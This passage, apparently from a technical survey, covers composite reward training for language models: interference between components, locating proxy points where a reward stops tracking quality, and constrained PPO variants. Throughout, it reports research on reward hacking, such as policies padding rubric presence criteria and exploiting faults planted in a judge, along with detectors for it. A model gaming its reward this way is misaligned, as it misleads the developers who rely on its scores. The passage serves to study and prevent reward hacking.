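| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.349 | 0.948 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.153 | 0.000 | 2 |
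| All three | 0.359 | 0.141 | 0.992 | 113 |

Accuracy ended at 0.535 when trained alone and at 0.359 when trained with the other two components. The two runs were close at first, averaging 0.51 and 0.47 over steps 20 to 40, and then diverged. Accuracy also fell slightly from its peak when trained alone, so some of the decline comes from the instability of reinforcement learning, but most of the decline appeared only under joint training.

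Training on accuracy alone also raised clarity from 0.030 to 0.893. Compared with that run, joint training ended with clarity 0.10 higher and accuracy 0.18 lower. The conciseness reward is the most likely cause of the lower accuracy, since responses were less than a quarter as long as in the accuracy-only run, but there are no runs on pairs of rewards to confirm this.

The pattern also appears on other tasks with a related model. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, Lu and Jiang rewarded programs for passing their tests and for being short. The pass rate fell from 0.565 to 0.424 as programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19. On XSum, a news summarization dataset, the rewards were coverage (how much of the reference summary's wording appears in the output), faithfulness (how much of the output's wording appears in the reference) and conciseness. As summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about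 4, coverage fell from 0.241 to 0.054, while faithfulness rose from 0.155 to 0.794 because such short summaries contain few words that could be wrong. The effects are large, but these are single runs with crude rewards.

### Where the sign of the covariance fails

If negative covariance caused these declines, it should have appeared in the training logs, but often it did not. The table below, from Lu and Jiang's equal-weight runs, includes two more datasets, IFEval (instructions that a program can check) and PKU-SafeRLHF (safety prompts). In both, "helpfulness" is only a word count up to a cap.

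| Component | Prompts with negative covariance | Change in test score |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval helpfulness | 42% | −0.04 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF helpfulness | 29% | +0.33 |
| XSum coverage | 2% | −0.19 |
| MBPP pass rate | 0% | −0.14 |
| MATH-500 accuracy | 0% | −0.14 from its peak |

Only the IFEval result matches the prediction, and the rewards in that experiment conflict by design, since one is higher for longer responses and another for shorter ones. On PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness nearly doubled despite frequent negative covariance. The three large declines occurred with almost no negative covariance.

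The sign could not have been negative for MBPP. Both rewards are pass or fail and have equal weights. With each weight scaled to 1, a working program scores at least 1 and a failing program at most 1, so working programs never have the lower average total. This holds for any two pass-or-fail components with equal weights, so the sign is informative only when the weights are unequal, the scores are graded or there are more than two components.

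Lu and Jiang attribute the mismatches to the law being local, since it describes a single small update. Another possible reason is that the idealized update treats each prompt separately, while a real model shares its parameters across prompts. Suppose every sampled program for a hard task fails. The pass reward is then constant and its covariance is zero, so the update favors the shortest failing program. If this shift toward short programs carries over to tasks the model used to solve, the pass rate falls even though the covariance is not negative on any prompt.

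Checking for gradient conflict, a common practice in multi-task learning, would not have revealed the interference either. This check compares the directions in which each reward would move the model's parameters. In Lu and Jiang's runs on three models, these directions were mostly neutral or slightly aligned.

### The same rewards on different models

Lu and Jiang repeated the MATH-500 experiment on three small models with ten ways of setting the weights, including their own controller, COVER. They found interference in 19 of the 30 runs, 18 on the two Qwen2.5 models and one on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, where the weighting was an equal-weight sum. Under GRPO, they found interference in 21 of 30 runs, 20 on the Qwen2.5 models and one on Qwen3, this time with a different weighting method.

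Results also varied among larger models. With weights that changed during training, Qwen2.5-7B-Base's accuracy fell from an early peak of 0.67 to 0.51, while Qwen3-8B-Base's rose from 0.31 to 0.80. Qwen3's responses also shortened from about 1,900 tokens to 650, but remained much longer than those of the other models.

Lu and Jiang's explanation is based on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. If $V$ is the expected combined score, $V^*$ its maximum and $\theta$ the model's parameters, the condition is

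$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\nabla_\theta V\|^2 \;\geq\; \mu\,(V^* - V)$$

With a positive $\mu$, the gradient can be zero only at the maximum, so training does not stall at a worse solution. In this analysis, $\mu$ is small when the model rarely produces the best response, when that response has a low combined score, or when the gradients from its tokens cancel out. Training could then settle on responses that do well only on the easy components. These quantities take too much compute to calculate for a modern language model, so this is a possible explanation, but nobody can yet use it as a test. A developer should check for interference on the model they plan to train. A smaller model from the same family may be a useful pilot, since interference appeared in both Qwen2.5 sizes and was mostly absent in both Qwen3 sizes.

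### Easy and hard criteria in rubrics

Rubrics contain many more components, and most reward a response for including something. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that check whether something is present, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% was on criteria that check for the absence of a problem, such as a false claim. After training with GRPO, the share of presence criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. By weight, the gain adds roughly 13 points to a 100-point reward and the loss subtracts about 0.2, so the decline has little effect on the total.

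The decline in absence criteria is small, and each configuration had only one training seed. Pairwise comparisons show a much clearer problem. On medical prompts, three frontier models preferred the trained policy's response 85.8% of the time when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's response 78.4% of the time without it. They rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher on completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness and 2.91 lower on conciseness. The training judge agreed with the frontier panel on about 92% of criteria, so its mistakes probably explain only part of the gap. Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence about presence criteria correlational.

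Scores on hard criteria do not always fall, though. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) grouped criteria by the untrained model's scores, classing those below 5 out of 10 as hard and those above 8.5 as easy. After training with fixed weights, a 7-billion-parameter model's average rose from 3.24 to 5.24 on hard criteria and from 9.37 to 9.51 on easy ones. Some of the rise on hard criteria may be regression to the mean, because grouping by low initial scores selects some criteria that scored low by chance. Even so, there is no sign of an overall decline, although a large gap remains between hard and easy criteria. Averages can hide failures on single requirements. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks for first-person role play, and the fixed weights rank a fluent, detailed response highly even though it is not in the first person.

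### A diagnostic routine

The easiest check is to edit existing answers and see how the reward changes, which requires no training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this with the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Paraphrasing an answer moved the reward by about one point, which gives a rough idea of the noise. A policy could therefore raise its reward by dropping its main recommendation and naming a relevant item. The later training runs went wrong in much the same way.

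The next step is to train briefly on each component alone and record every component's score. If a component rises without being in the reward, as clarity did on MATH-500, it may not need a reward of its own. If training on one component alone ruins the others' scores, that component needs a limit or a better definition. If a component falls even in its own run, the cause is the reward or the training settings, not interference. Three components take three runs, compared with 25 for a grid search that tries five values of each of the two free weights.

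During joint training, each component's score on held-out prompts should be plotted separately, alongside response length and the reference score. These checks should start early, because in the medical experiment appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps. When a judge scores a component, a second judge helps separate real gains from the training judge's mistakes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge from another model family score the same responses every 20 steps, and tracks the share of criteria that the training judge accepts but the stronger one rejects.

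The covariances come from the same responses that training already samples. For $K$ responses to one prompt, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Cov}}(r_i, r_j) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_i^{(k)} - \bar{r}_i\big)\big(r_j^{(k)} - \bar{r}_j\big)$$

The developer should compute this covariance within each prompt, then average across prompts. Easy problems tend to get short, correct answers and hard ones long, wrong answers, so pooling all the responses can make brevity and accuracy look compatible even if longer attempts at any given problem succeed more often. GRPO also compares responses only within a prompt. An estimate from eight responses to one prompt is very noisy, so the average needs many prompts. The developer should also count the prompts on which a component never varies, because their zero covariances can hide the problem suspected on MBPP. The sign of the covariance was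 misleading often enough in Lu and Jiang's runs that the developer should keep watching the test scores even when it is positive.

Finally, someone should read the outputs on which the components disagree. The most useful are responses that score high overall but fail the most important component, ideally read alongside a response to the same prompt that passes it but scores lower overall. Cases where two judges disagree are also worth reading. When Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 criteria that the training judge had wrongly accepted, 36% were compound requirements that the response only partly met. In another 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response never said. Both errors call for a clearer criterion or a better judge, because a constraint on a faulty score would only enforce its errors. If the score is sound and the model is still sacrificing it for gains elsewhere, the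 component needs a minimum that those gains cannot offset. That minimum should come from runs that train the components together, since correlation between them can change the point at which each one stops tracking quality.

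## Finding where a component reward stops tracking quality

Developers sometimes take the threshold for a component constraint from policy, as with a limit on harmful answers, but no policy specifies how much brevity or word overlap is enough. For these components, the useful threshold is the proxy point, the value at which the component reward stops tracking quality.

To define it more exactly, let $v_i(\pi)$ be the average score on component $i$ under policy $\pi$, and $Q(\pi)$ the average reference score. A training run on component $i$ passes through policies $\pi_0, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_T$, and the proxy point is the component's value at the best of them:

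$$\theta_i^* = v_i(\pi_{t^*}), \qquad t^* = \arg\max_t\, Q(\pi_t)$$

A developer can identify the peak only after the run has passed it, so they have to overoptimize on purpose, record the component reward's value at the peak, and restart training from the reference policy.

### Training on one component until quality falls

Moskovitz and colleagues ran their GPT-2 experiment on conversations from the DailyDialog dataset, with 35,000 lines for training and 3,000 each for validation and testing. The model read five lines of context before writing the next. In five runs with different random seeds, they rewarded only METEOR, which measures similarity to what the human speaker said. In another five, they rewarded only the intent score. They used no KL penalty in any of the ten runs, since one might have held the policy back before quality began to fall.

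During each run they recorded the reference score, the KL divergence and both components, including the one that the run did not reward. They then plotted the reference score against the value of the rewarded component. For both components, the reference score rose and then fell, and the component's value at the peak is its separate proxy point. The reference score also rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Each of the ten runs lasted 128,000 steps and took 8 to 10 hours on one A100 GPU, for a total of 80 to 100 hours.

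The reference score combined its six automatic metrics as follows:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x_{\text{SacreBLEU}} + x_{\text{ROUGE-2}} + x_{\text{BLEU}}}{3} + \frac{x_{\text{unique}} + x_{\text{vocab}} + x_{\text{length}}}{3}\right)$$

The first three metrics measure word overlap with the human reply. The others measure diversity, using counts of three-word sequences and the length of the longest output. Each metric is scaled from 0 to 1 across the range of values seen in the ten runs.

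Moskovitz and colleagues chose the metrics to produce a peak and state that they did not aim to model human preferences, so the two peaks are not evidence that people would start to dislike the text at those values. The experiment can still test whether the procedure finds a peak where there is one, and whether training toward it raises the reference score. Half of that score also overlaps with METEOR, since both count words shared with the human reply. The outputs are poor. For example, the policy trained to the final thresholds outputs "What did you do?" when a speaker says that New York University has turned them down, whereas the human reply in the data is sympathetic.

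### Fitting a surface to both components

A separate proxy point depends on the other component's scores during the run. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore pooled the records from all ten runs and fitted a polynomial surface of degree 10 that gives the reference score as a function of the intent and METEOR scores. They took the surface's highest point, at 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR, as the *joint proxy point*.

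A polynomial this flexible can rise sharply where no data constrain it. They estimated how densely the records covered each part of the map and hid the surface where the density fell below a cutoff, to prevent a false maximum there. They call this rule purely heuristic. The maximum is a prediction from the fitted surface, since no single run had reached it.

The method would need changes to handle more than two components. A degree-10 polynomial has 66 coefficients in two variables, 286 in three and 1,001 in four. The ten runs made 100 updates each, so they could supply at most about 1,000 records, and neighboring records come from nearly identical policies. A quadratic surface in four variables has only 15 coefficients and would be a safer choice. Runs that optimize a single component may never reach the region where all the scores are fairly high at once, so a developer should add a few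 runs that optimize mixtures of components.

### Why joint and separate points differ

Suppose two components, $a$ and $b$, both improve answers at first, but both also make them longer, and length does more harm when both are high. An invented formula for the reference score might be

$$Q = 2a + 2b - a^2 - b^2 - ab$$

where the last term is the shared harm. The highest point of this surface is at $a = b = 0.67$. Where a run on $a$ alone reaches its peak depends on how much $b$ rises along with it. The problem is symmetric, so a run on $b$ alone gives the same value.

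| What the other component does during a run | Separate proxy point | Reference score with both components at that value |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rises half as fast | 0.86 | 1.22 |
| Rises equally fast | 0.67 | 1.33 |

If the other component stays at zero while a run optimizes one component, the harm the two cause together doesn't appear, and the estimated threshold is too high. A separate run passes through the joint maximum only when the two components rise equally. If the components instead made each other more useful, the thresholds estimated from separate runs would be too low.

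In the dialogue experiment, Moskovitz and colleagues used the same constrained method to train toward the joint point and toward the two separate points. Training toward the joint point gave better reference scores.

### How much an error in the threshold matters

With thresholds 10% below the joint point, the reference score rose faster at first. The policy soon met these easy targets, and training could then pull it back toward the reference policy. But the score leveled off lower, because training held both components short of the range where they were still useful. With thresholds 10% above the joint point, the policy struggled to meet the targets throughout the run. Training ignored the KL term and pushed the components past the point where they helped, so the final score was again worse.

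The test moved both thresholds together, so it doesn't show which matters more. A 10% change is also large compared with the range of scores. In the runs on METEOR alone, the plotted scores ran from about 0.18 to 0.23, and 10% of the METEOR threshold is 0.023, almost half of that range. For a learned reward model, a percentage would be meaningless because the scale has no natural zero. It is better to measure an error in such a threshold as a share of the distance between the component's starting value and its proxy point.

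### Searching for thresholds in one run

Ten exploratory runs take a lot of compute, so Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for the thresholds during a single run. They used Nelder–Mead, a hill-climbing method from 1965 that needs a score for each candidate set of thresholds but no gradients. With $N$ thresholds, it keeps $N+1$ candidates, which form a triangle when there are two components. For each candidate, they trained the policy until its average scores reached the two thresholds, measured the reference score, and moved on to the next.

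The method then tries to replace the worst corner. In this invented search, the triangle starts with corners A, B and C.

| Candidate | Intent | METEOR | Reference score | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Worst corner |
| B | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.55 | |
| C | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.60 | Best corner |
| D: reflect A | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.65 | Better than C, so go further |
| E: expand | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.62 | Worse than D, so D replaces A |
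| F: reflect B | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.54 | Worse than B, so turn back |
| G: contract | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.61 | Better than B, so G replaces B |

To reflect A, we take the midpoint of B and C, which is (0.45, 0.16), and go the same distance beyond it, to (0.48, 0.18). The expansion goes twice that distance. B is now the worst corner, and its reflection fails, so the next candidate lies halfway between B and the midpoint of C and D. If that had failed too, the whole triangle would have shrunk toward its best corner. (The paper's pseudocode writes most of these comparisons as if a lower score were better, so anyone implementing it has to reverse them.)

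Three practical fixes made the search work. The first triangle lies close to the scores of the untrained policy, because random starting thresholds often combined values that no policy could reach together, such as a very high METEOR score and a very low intent score. Each candidate gets at most an eighth of the total training steps, and then the search scores the policy as it stands. If a new candidate is within 5% of an earlier one on both thresholds, the search reuses the earlier score.

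The search had a tight budget of 256,000 steps, which set the cap at 32,000 per candidate. The seven candidates in the table could use up 224,000 steps. The rule for reusing scores treats every intent threshold from 0.456 to 0.504 as equal to 0.48, and that interval covers about half of the plotted range, which runs from about 0.42 to 0.52. The policy also carries over from one candidate to the next, so a late candidate's score partly reflects training on earlier ones.

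Even so, the search ended with a strong reference score. It took about 20 hours, compared with 88 to 110 hours for ten exploratory runs and a final one. Some searches found the highest point of the fitted surface, but another stopped at a lower peak. Moskovitz and colleagues warn that the region of reachable thresholds was small, so the first triangle had a moderate chance of already containing a reasonable pair of thresholds. They did not test the search on more than two components.

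### What can move the peak

Setting a threshold means assuming that two policies with the same average component scores are equally good, which can be badly wrong. *What Broke & Why* describes a search agent whose reward, an F1 score that gives partial credit for overlapping words, held at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. No limit on the average reward would have caught the decline. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) located a proxy point for a learned reward model in much the same way, and the reference score kept changing while training held the reward near that point.

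The optimization method also matters. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) analyzes a model with five possible outputs and a proxy that overrates two rare, bad ones. Reweighting the outputs freely raised true quality from 0.31 to a peak of about 0.67, but stronger optimization lowered it to 0.40. Picking the best of several samples raised quality to a peak of about 0.68, after which it declined toward 0.10. With a second proxy, whose largest error was on the most common output, both methods lowered quality from the start. A component reward like this second proxy has no useful range and should be left out.

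The same concern applies to the KL penalty. Moskovitz and colleagues found their thresholds in runs without one, then used them in training that penalizes divergence from the reference policy. A policy can reach the same METEOR score with less damage to the text if it diverges less from the reference, in which case quality may peak at a higher score than the one they measured.

*Critical-State RL* (2026) uses a toy model to show how far hidden damage can shift the peak in quality. Training raises a reward of $1 - e^{-\theta}$, while true quality is that reward minus the damage, $c\theta$. Quality peaks where the reward and the damage grow at the same rate, at $e^{-\theta} = c$, so the proxy point (the reward at that peak) is $1 - c$. Raising $c$ from 0.08 to 0.45 lowers the proxy point from 0.92 to 0.55 and moves the peak from step 22 to step 2. The reward follows the same curve in both cases,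 so $c$ can't be determined from the reward alone.

When a policy starts exploiting a faulty reward also depends on the prompts. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known faults in a judge, such as a bonus for certain words or for self-praise, and trained Qwen3-4B against it. They also recorded the score without the bonus, which showed when exploitation began. With a bonus for certain words, it began around step 116 on general instructions and around step 460 on medical questions. Over six runs the onset ranged from step 68 to step 478, and in two further settings the policy never exploited the fault. Exploitation generally began sooner when the rewarded habit was more common in good answers than in bad ones early in training.

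Replacing the reward model also shifts the point where quality peaks. In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that repeatedly retraining the reward model reduced overoptimization, though the gains began to level off after three rounds. A threshold measured for one reward model should be checked again before it is used for its successor.

### What an average hides

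Many responses can be bad even when the average is correctly located. This is easy to calculate for best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that as $n$ grows, true quality can only rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

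Let $u$ be a response's position, from 0 to 1, when the untrained model's responses are ranked from lowest to highest component score. The highest-scoring of $n$ sampled responses has an average position of $n/(n+1)$. Suppose true quality equals $u$ for the lower 95% of responses but is zero for the top 5%, whose high scores are misleading. The average quality of the highest-scoring response is then $\frac{n}{n+1}(0.95)^{n+1}$.

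| Samples $n$ | Average position on the component | Chosen responses from the faulty top 5% | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 19% | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 56% | 0.39 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 96% | 0.04 |

The component is accurate up to a score of 0.95, but the best average score is 0.80, and at that average almost a fifth of the responses are worthless. This policy would still exactly meet a constraint with a target average of 0.80.

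Differences between prompts have a similar effect. Suppose short factual questions are best answered at a detail score of 0.4 and essay requests at 0.8. With equal numbers of each, the right average is 0.6, but a policy can also reach 0.6 by giving every prompt the same medium amount of detail, which suits neither kind. If factual questions later make up 80% of the prompts, the right average falls to 0.48. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that prompts differ in the highest reward they allow, so a single global target can cause reward hacking on some of them. A developer can check for such differences by plotting the reference score separately for each kind of prompt. If the peaks are far apart, each kind needs its own threshold.

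### How many labels it takes to see a peak

The automatic metrics in the dialogue experiment cost almost nothing to compute. With human raters, the developer has to decide how many answers to label at each checkpoint. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the ratings and $\delta$ the true difference in average quality between two checkpoints. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each checkpoint needs about

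$$n \approx \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

labels. Using the same prompts at both checkpoints removes some of the noise. If the ratings of two answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, it halves the number. The table assumes ratings between 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25.

| True drop from the peak | Labels per checkpoint, different prompts | Labels per checkpoint, same prompts |
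|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 98 | 49 |
| 0.05 | 392 | 196 |
| 0.02 | 2,450 | 1,225 |

Ten checkpoints with 196 labels each require 1,960 labels per run, or 19,600 for ten runs. At about $0.41 per answer, the price of Wu and colleagues' rankings, labeling the ten runs would cost roughly $8,000.

The highest of ten noisy averages also tends to be too high. With 196 labels, each average has a standard error of 0.018, so even if quality never changed, the best of ten independent checkpoints would appear about 0.027 above the true level. The developer should therefore label a fresh set of answers from the apparent peak and from a later checkpoint before concluding that quality declined. Labeling more answers does not show how results vary between random seeds, which requires more training runs.

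Locating the peak precisely is much harder than showing that one exists. Near a smooth peak, quality falls with the square of the distance from it. Halving the distance between a checkpoint at the peak and one near it therefore makes the difference in quality four times smaller, and detecting that difference takes sixteen times as many labels. Fitting a curve to all the checkpoints makes better use of the labels than comparing two checkpoints, provided the curve has roughly the right shape.

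Missing the best stopping point slightly may lower quality only a little. In the toy model from *Critical-State RL*, with $c$ at 0.15 and some noise in the evaluations, a stopping rule based on true quality stopped at step 9 on average and scored 0.560 out of a possible 0.565. A rule based only on the training reward stopped ten steps later and scored 0.547. Declines in real training can be steeper, as in the medical experiment, where appropriateness fell 20 points within 50 steps.

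Labels from a single checkpoint can also indicate whether the peak has passed. For a softened version of best-of-$n$, Khalaf and colleagues show that quality peaks where the covariance between the proxy and true quality is zero. This agrees with Lu and Jiang's local covariance law when the reference score replaces a component, so a positive covariance suggests that the peak is still ahead. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 takes about 200 labeled responses, and a correlation of 0.1 takes about 800. The sample should include several responses per prompt, as for the covariances between components. This check can only supplement the curve, because the sign of the covariance often misled Lu and Jiang.

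### Getting by with fewer labels

An automated evaluator can replace people for most of the search. Khalaf and colleagues suggest a one-time calibration with a language-model judge, or with a reward model that takes too much compute to use throughout training. The calibration then depends on the evaluator, whose errors may resemble the component's, so people should still rate a sample of outputs from both sides of the apparent peak.

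*EvalStop* (2026) stops training after several consecutive declines in an evaluation score. On simulated training curves, 98.3% of its stops were correct, and it interrupted 1.5% of healthy runs. A rule based on training loss caught 38.3% of the runs that were going wrong and stopped 24.7% of the healthy ones, because the loss levels off in both kinds of run. Real evaluations may be noisier than the simulated ones. Four equally good checkpoints have a 1 in 24 chance of showing three declines in a row, and a long run contains many sets of four.

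Other methods look inside the model for signs that it is exploiting the reward, without any new ratings. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) reports that energy loss, a quantity it measures in the model's final layer, rises during reinforcement learning and rises excessively in responses that exploit the reward. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) compared the model's internal states for small groups of normal and overoptimized responses and found them more similar within each group than between the two. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a reward-hacking detector to decide when to stop training. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, this gave better results than a KL penalty, although GPT-4 was the judge.

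Dai and colleagues instead check whether responses resemble the reward model's training data. They train the reward model to predict the next token in that data as well as the score, then count how many tokens in each new response it gives a near-zero probability. The reward model agreed with the reference model on 75.9% of comparisons when responses had no such tokens, but on only 58.1% when they did. The number of these tokens rose sharply as ordinary training began to overoptimize. The count would miss a policy that exploits the reward model's errors on familiar text, for instance by repeating a phrase that the raters always liked.

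A geometric argument also supports stopping without labels. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) represents each policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action, so the set of possible policies forms a solid with flat faces. Training moves in the direction of the proxy reward until it hits a face, then turns and follows that face. If the proxy and the true reward point in similar directions, the first stretch improves both, but after a turn the path may lead away from the true reward. The paper derives an early-stopping rule from this geometry, but to use such a rule, the developer needs some idea of the angle between the two rewards, which is hard to get without reference scores.

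None of these internal signals gives a threshold for a particular component. They indicate that responses have become unusual, but an unusual response may be an improvement, and with a composite reward any component could be the cause. The signals are more useful for choosing which responses people should rate. A developer can save checkpoints while training on one component, note where the signal jumps, and have people rate answers from just before and after the jump. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) also found that mixing a small amount of ground truth into training reduced reward hacking, so some of the labels might be more useful as part of the reward.

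Repeated runs usually give somewhat different peaks. Dai and colleagues used the most conservative one. This choice gives up part of the component's useful range, but the developer can raise the threshold later if the reference score is still rising when training reaches it.

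## Writing the thresholds into the training objective

A weighted sum of rewards cannot express a threshold. To use thresholds, a developer has to divide the rewards into one quantity to maximize and a set of conditions on the rest.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning usually models a problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule for which state follows each action, and a reward. A *constrained Markov decision process* has several reward functions. One sets the objective and the others limit which policies are acceptable, as Csaba Szepesvári explains in a blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020).

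Let $v_i(\pi)$ again be the average score on component $i$ under policy $\pi$, and let $v_0(\pi)$ be the average of the *task reward*, the quantity to maximize. With a threshold $\theta_i$ for each component, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\; v_0(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v_i(\pi) \geq \theta_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

The conditions apply to averages, so single responses can still fall short. The usual way to solve such a problem is to attach a Lagrange multiplier $\mu_i \geq 0$ to each condition and form the *Lagrangian*:

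$$L(\pi,\mu) = v_0(\pi) + \sum_i \mu_i\,\big(v_i(\pi) - \theta_i\big)$$

We then look for the policy with the highest $L$, assuming that for each policy the multipliers take the values that make $L$ as low as possible. Suppose correctness averages 0.50 and its threshold is 0.60. The bracket is −0.10, so a large enough multiplier can make $L$ as low as we like, which rules out any policy that violates a condition. If a policy meets every condition, no bracket is negative, so setting the multipliers to zero gives the lowest $L$, which is just $v_0$. The solution is therefore the policy with the highest $v_0$ among those that meet every condition.

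If we hold the multipliers fixed, the terms $\mu_i\theta_i$ are constants, and the policy has to maximize the weighted sum $v_0 + \sum_i \mu_i v_i$. A standard algorithm such as PPO can do this. Moskovitz and colleagues compute one advantage for the task reward and one for each component, then add them up using weights based on the current multipliers.

### Floors, ceilings and equalities

The conditions above are floors. Reversing the inequality gives a ceiling, and replacing it with an equals sign gives an equality constraint. Each type of constraint allows a different range of weights for a component.

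| Constraint | Requirement | Weight on the component |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | $v_i \geq \theta_i$ | Positive or zero |
| Ceiling | $v_i \leq \theta_i$ | Negative or zero |
| Equality | $v_i = \theta_i$ | Positive, negative or zero |

A floor stops influencing training once the component is safely above its threshold, because the floor's multiplier falls to zero. The component can still rise if training on something else improves it. Under an equality constraint, the multiplier turns negative when the component overshoots, and training then penalizes high scores on that component until the average comes back down.

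The scores of a learned reward model have no natural zero. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, point out that a fixed threshold therefore makes sense only for one choice of zero, so a floor of 2.0 is meaningless for a retrained reward model with a different zero. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, avoid this by requiring the trained policy's average score to exceed the reference policy's by a margin, such as 0.5 points. A margin doesn't depend on where zero lies, though it still depends on the size of the units.

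### Minus the KL divergence as the task reward

If every component has a constraint, the developer still needs something to maximize. Moskovitz and colleagues use the negative KL divergence from the reference policy as the task reward. Many policies may satisfy the same thresholds, and maximizing this reward selects the one closest to the reference policy. They cite Gao and colleagues, who compare KL divergence to a resource that the policy uses up to gain reward.

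Minimizing the KL divergence while constraining the reward components reverses their roles in ordinary RLHF, where training maximizes the components and keeps the divergence near a target. The constraints are necessary because without them the best policy would be the reference policy, whose divergence is zero.

### Five ways to train on the same two components

In the GPT-2 dialogue experiment, Moskovitz and colleagues compared three constrained methods with two fixed-weight methods. They set the thresholds at the joint proxy point, which was 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

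| Method | Training maximizes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | Weighted sum of the components | KL divergence near a target |
| PPO-SAT | Minus the weighted squared distance from the thresholds | KL divergence near a target |
| µ-PPO | Minus the KL divergence | A floor on each component |
| ξ-PPO | Minus the KL divergence | An equality on each component |
| All-PPO | Weighted sum of the components | A ceiling on each component, KL divergence near a target |

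Ordinary PPO and PPO-SAT need fixed weights, which Moskovitz and colleagues tuned with ten runs per method, the same number they had used to find the thresholds. The ten settings for ordinary PPO combined weights between 0.25 and 1.0. Four gave intent and METEOR equal weight and differed only in scale, which mostly changes the relative strength of the KL penalty. PPO adjusts that penalty during training anyway, so the ten runs effectively tested fewer than ten different settings.

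Each method then ran for 128,000 steps with five random seeds. µ-PPO and ξ-PPO reached the highest reference scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. The plotted scores range from about 0.58 to 0.70, but every method's sample outputs are weak. In one example, a doctor is about to examine a patient with a sore throat. The ξ-PPO policy produces a sensible question about a fever, while the ordinary PPO policy produces a complaint that the patient is always busy.

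The component averages mostly satisfied the constraints. ξ-PPO brought both close to their thresholds, and All-PPO kept both below. µ-PPO reached both thresholds, but its intent score kept rising past 0.48, which Moskovitz and colleagues suggest may explain why it finished slightly behind ξ-PPO. The test at three times the training length included only ordinary PPO and the more stable ξ-PPO, so it doesn't show whether µ-PPO's intent score would have continued to rise.

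PPO-SAT has a problem that better tuning would not solve. Its reward for a line of dialogue is

$$r_{\text{SAT}} = -\sum_i \alpha_i\,(r_i - \theta_i)^2$$

where $\alpha_i$ is a fixed weight. The intent score of a single line is always 0 or 1, so no line can score 0.48. If training applies the formula to each line as written, a line with the right intent loses $0.52^2 = 0.27$ points and a line with the wrong intent loses only $0.48^2 = 0.23$. The intent term then slightly favors getting the intent wrong. A penalty on the distance between the *average* and the threshold would not have this effect.

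### Why All-PPO did worse

All-PPO looks like the most direct way to raise each component up to its proxy point and no further. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute its weaker results to instability, which they say is common when a constraint opposes the objective. We can see the problem with a single component of weight $\alpha$ and a ceiling $\theta$. Ignoring the KL penalty, the Lagrangian is

$$L = \alpha v - \mu(v - \theta) = (\alpha - \mu)\,v + \mu\theta$$

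The policy gains by raising the component as far as it can if $\mu$ is less than $\alpha$, and by lowering it as far as it can if $\mu$ is greater. At $\mu = \alpha$ every policy is equally good, so no multiplier makes training push the policy to the threshold and hold it there. The component climbs past its ceiling, the multiplier grows until it exceeds $\alpha$, the component drops, and the cycle repeats.

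*ReLOAD* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) shows this behavior in a toy problem with two actions. The agent earned a point for choosing one of them but could choose it at most half the time. Its average reward over training approached one half, while the expected reward of its current policy kept swinging above and below that value.

The dialogue experiment shows similar swings. In an example run of All-PPO, the plotted intent scores range from about 0.25 to 0.65, around a ceiling of 0.48. Different runs swing at different times, so averaging over seeds hides the swings, and All-PPO's averaged curves stay below both ceilings. The swings tend to be worst when the threshold lies in the middle of a component's range. Near either end, one reward dominates and the policy has less room to move.

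It probably also did not help that All-PPO still needs fixed weights for its sum and does not require either component to reach its threshold. A policy that scores low on both components satisfies both ceilings.

### The best policy for a given set of weights

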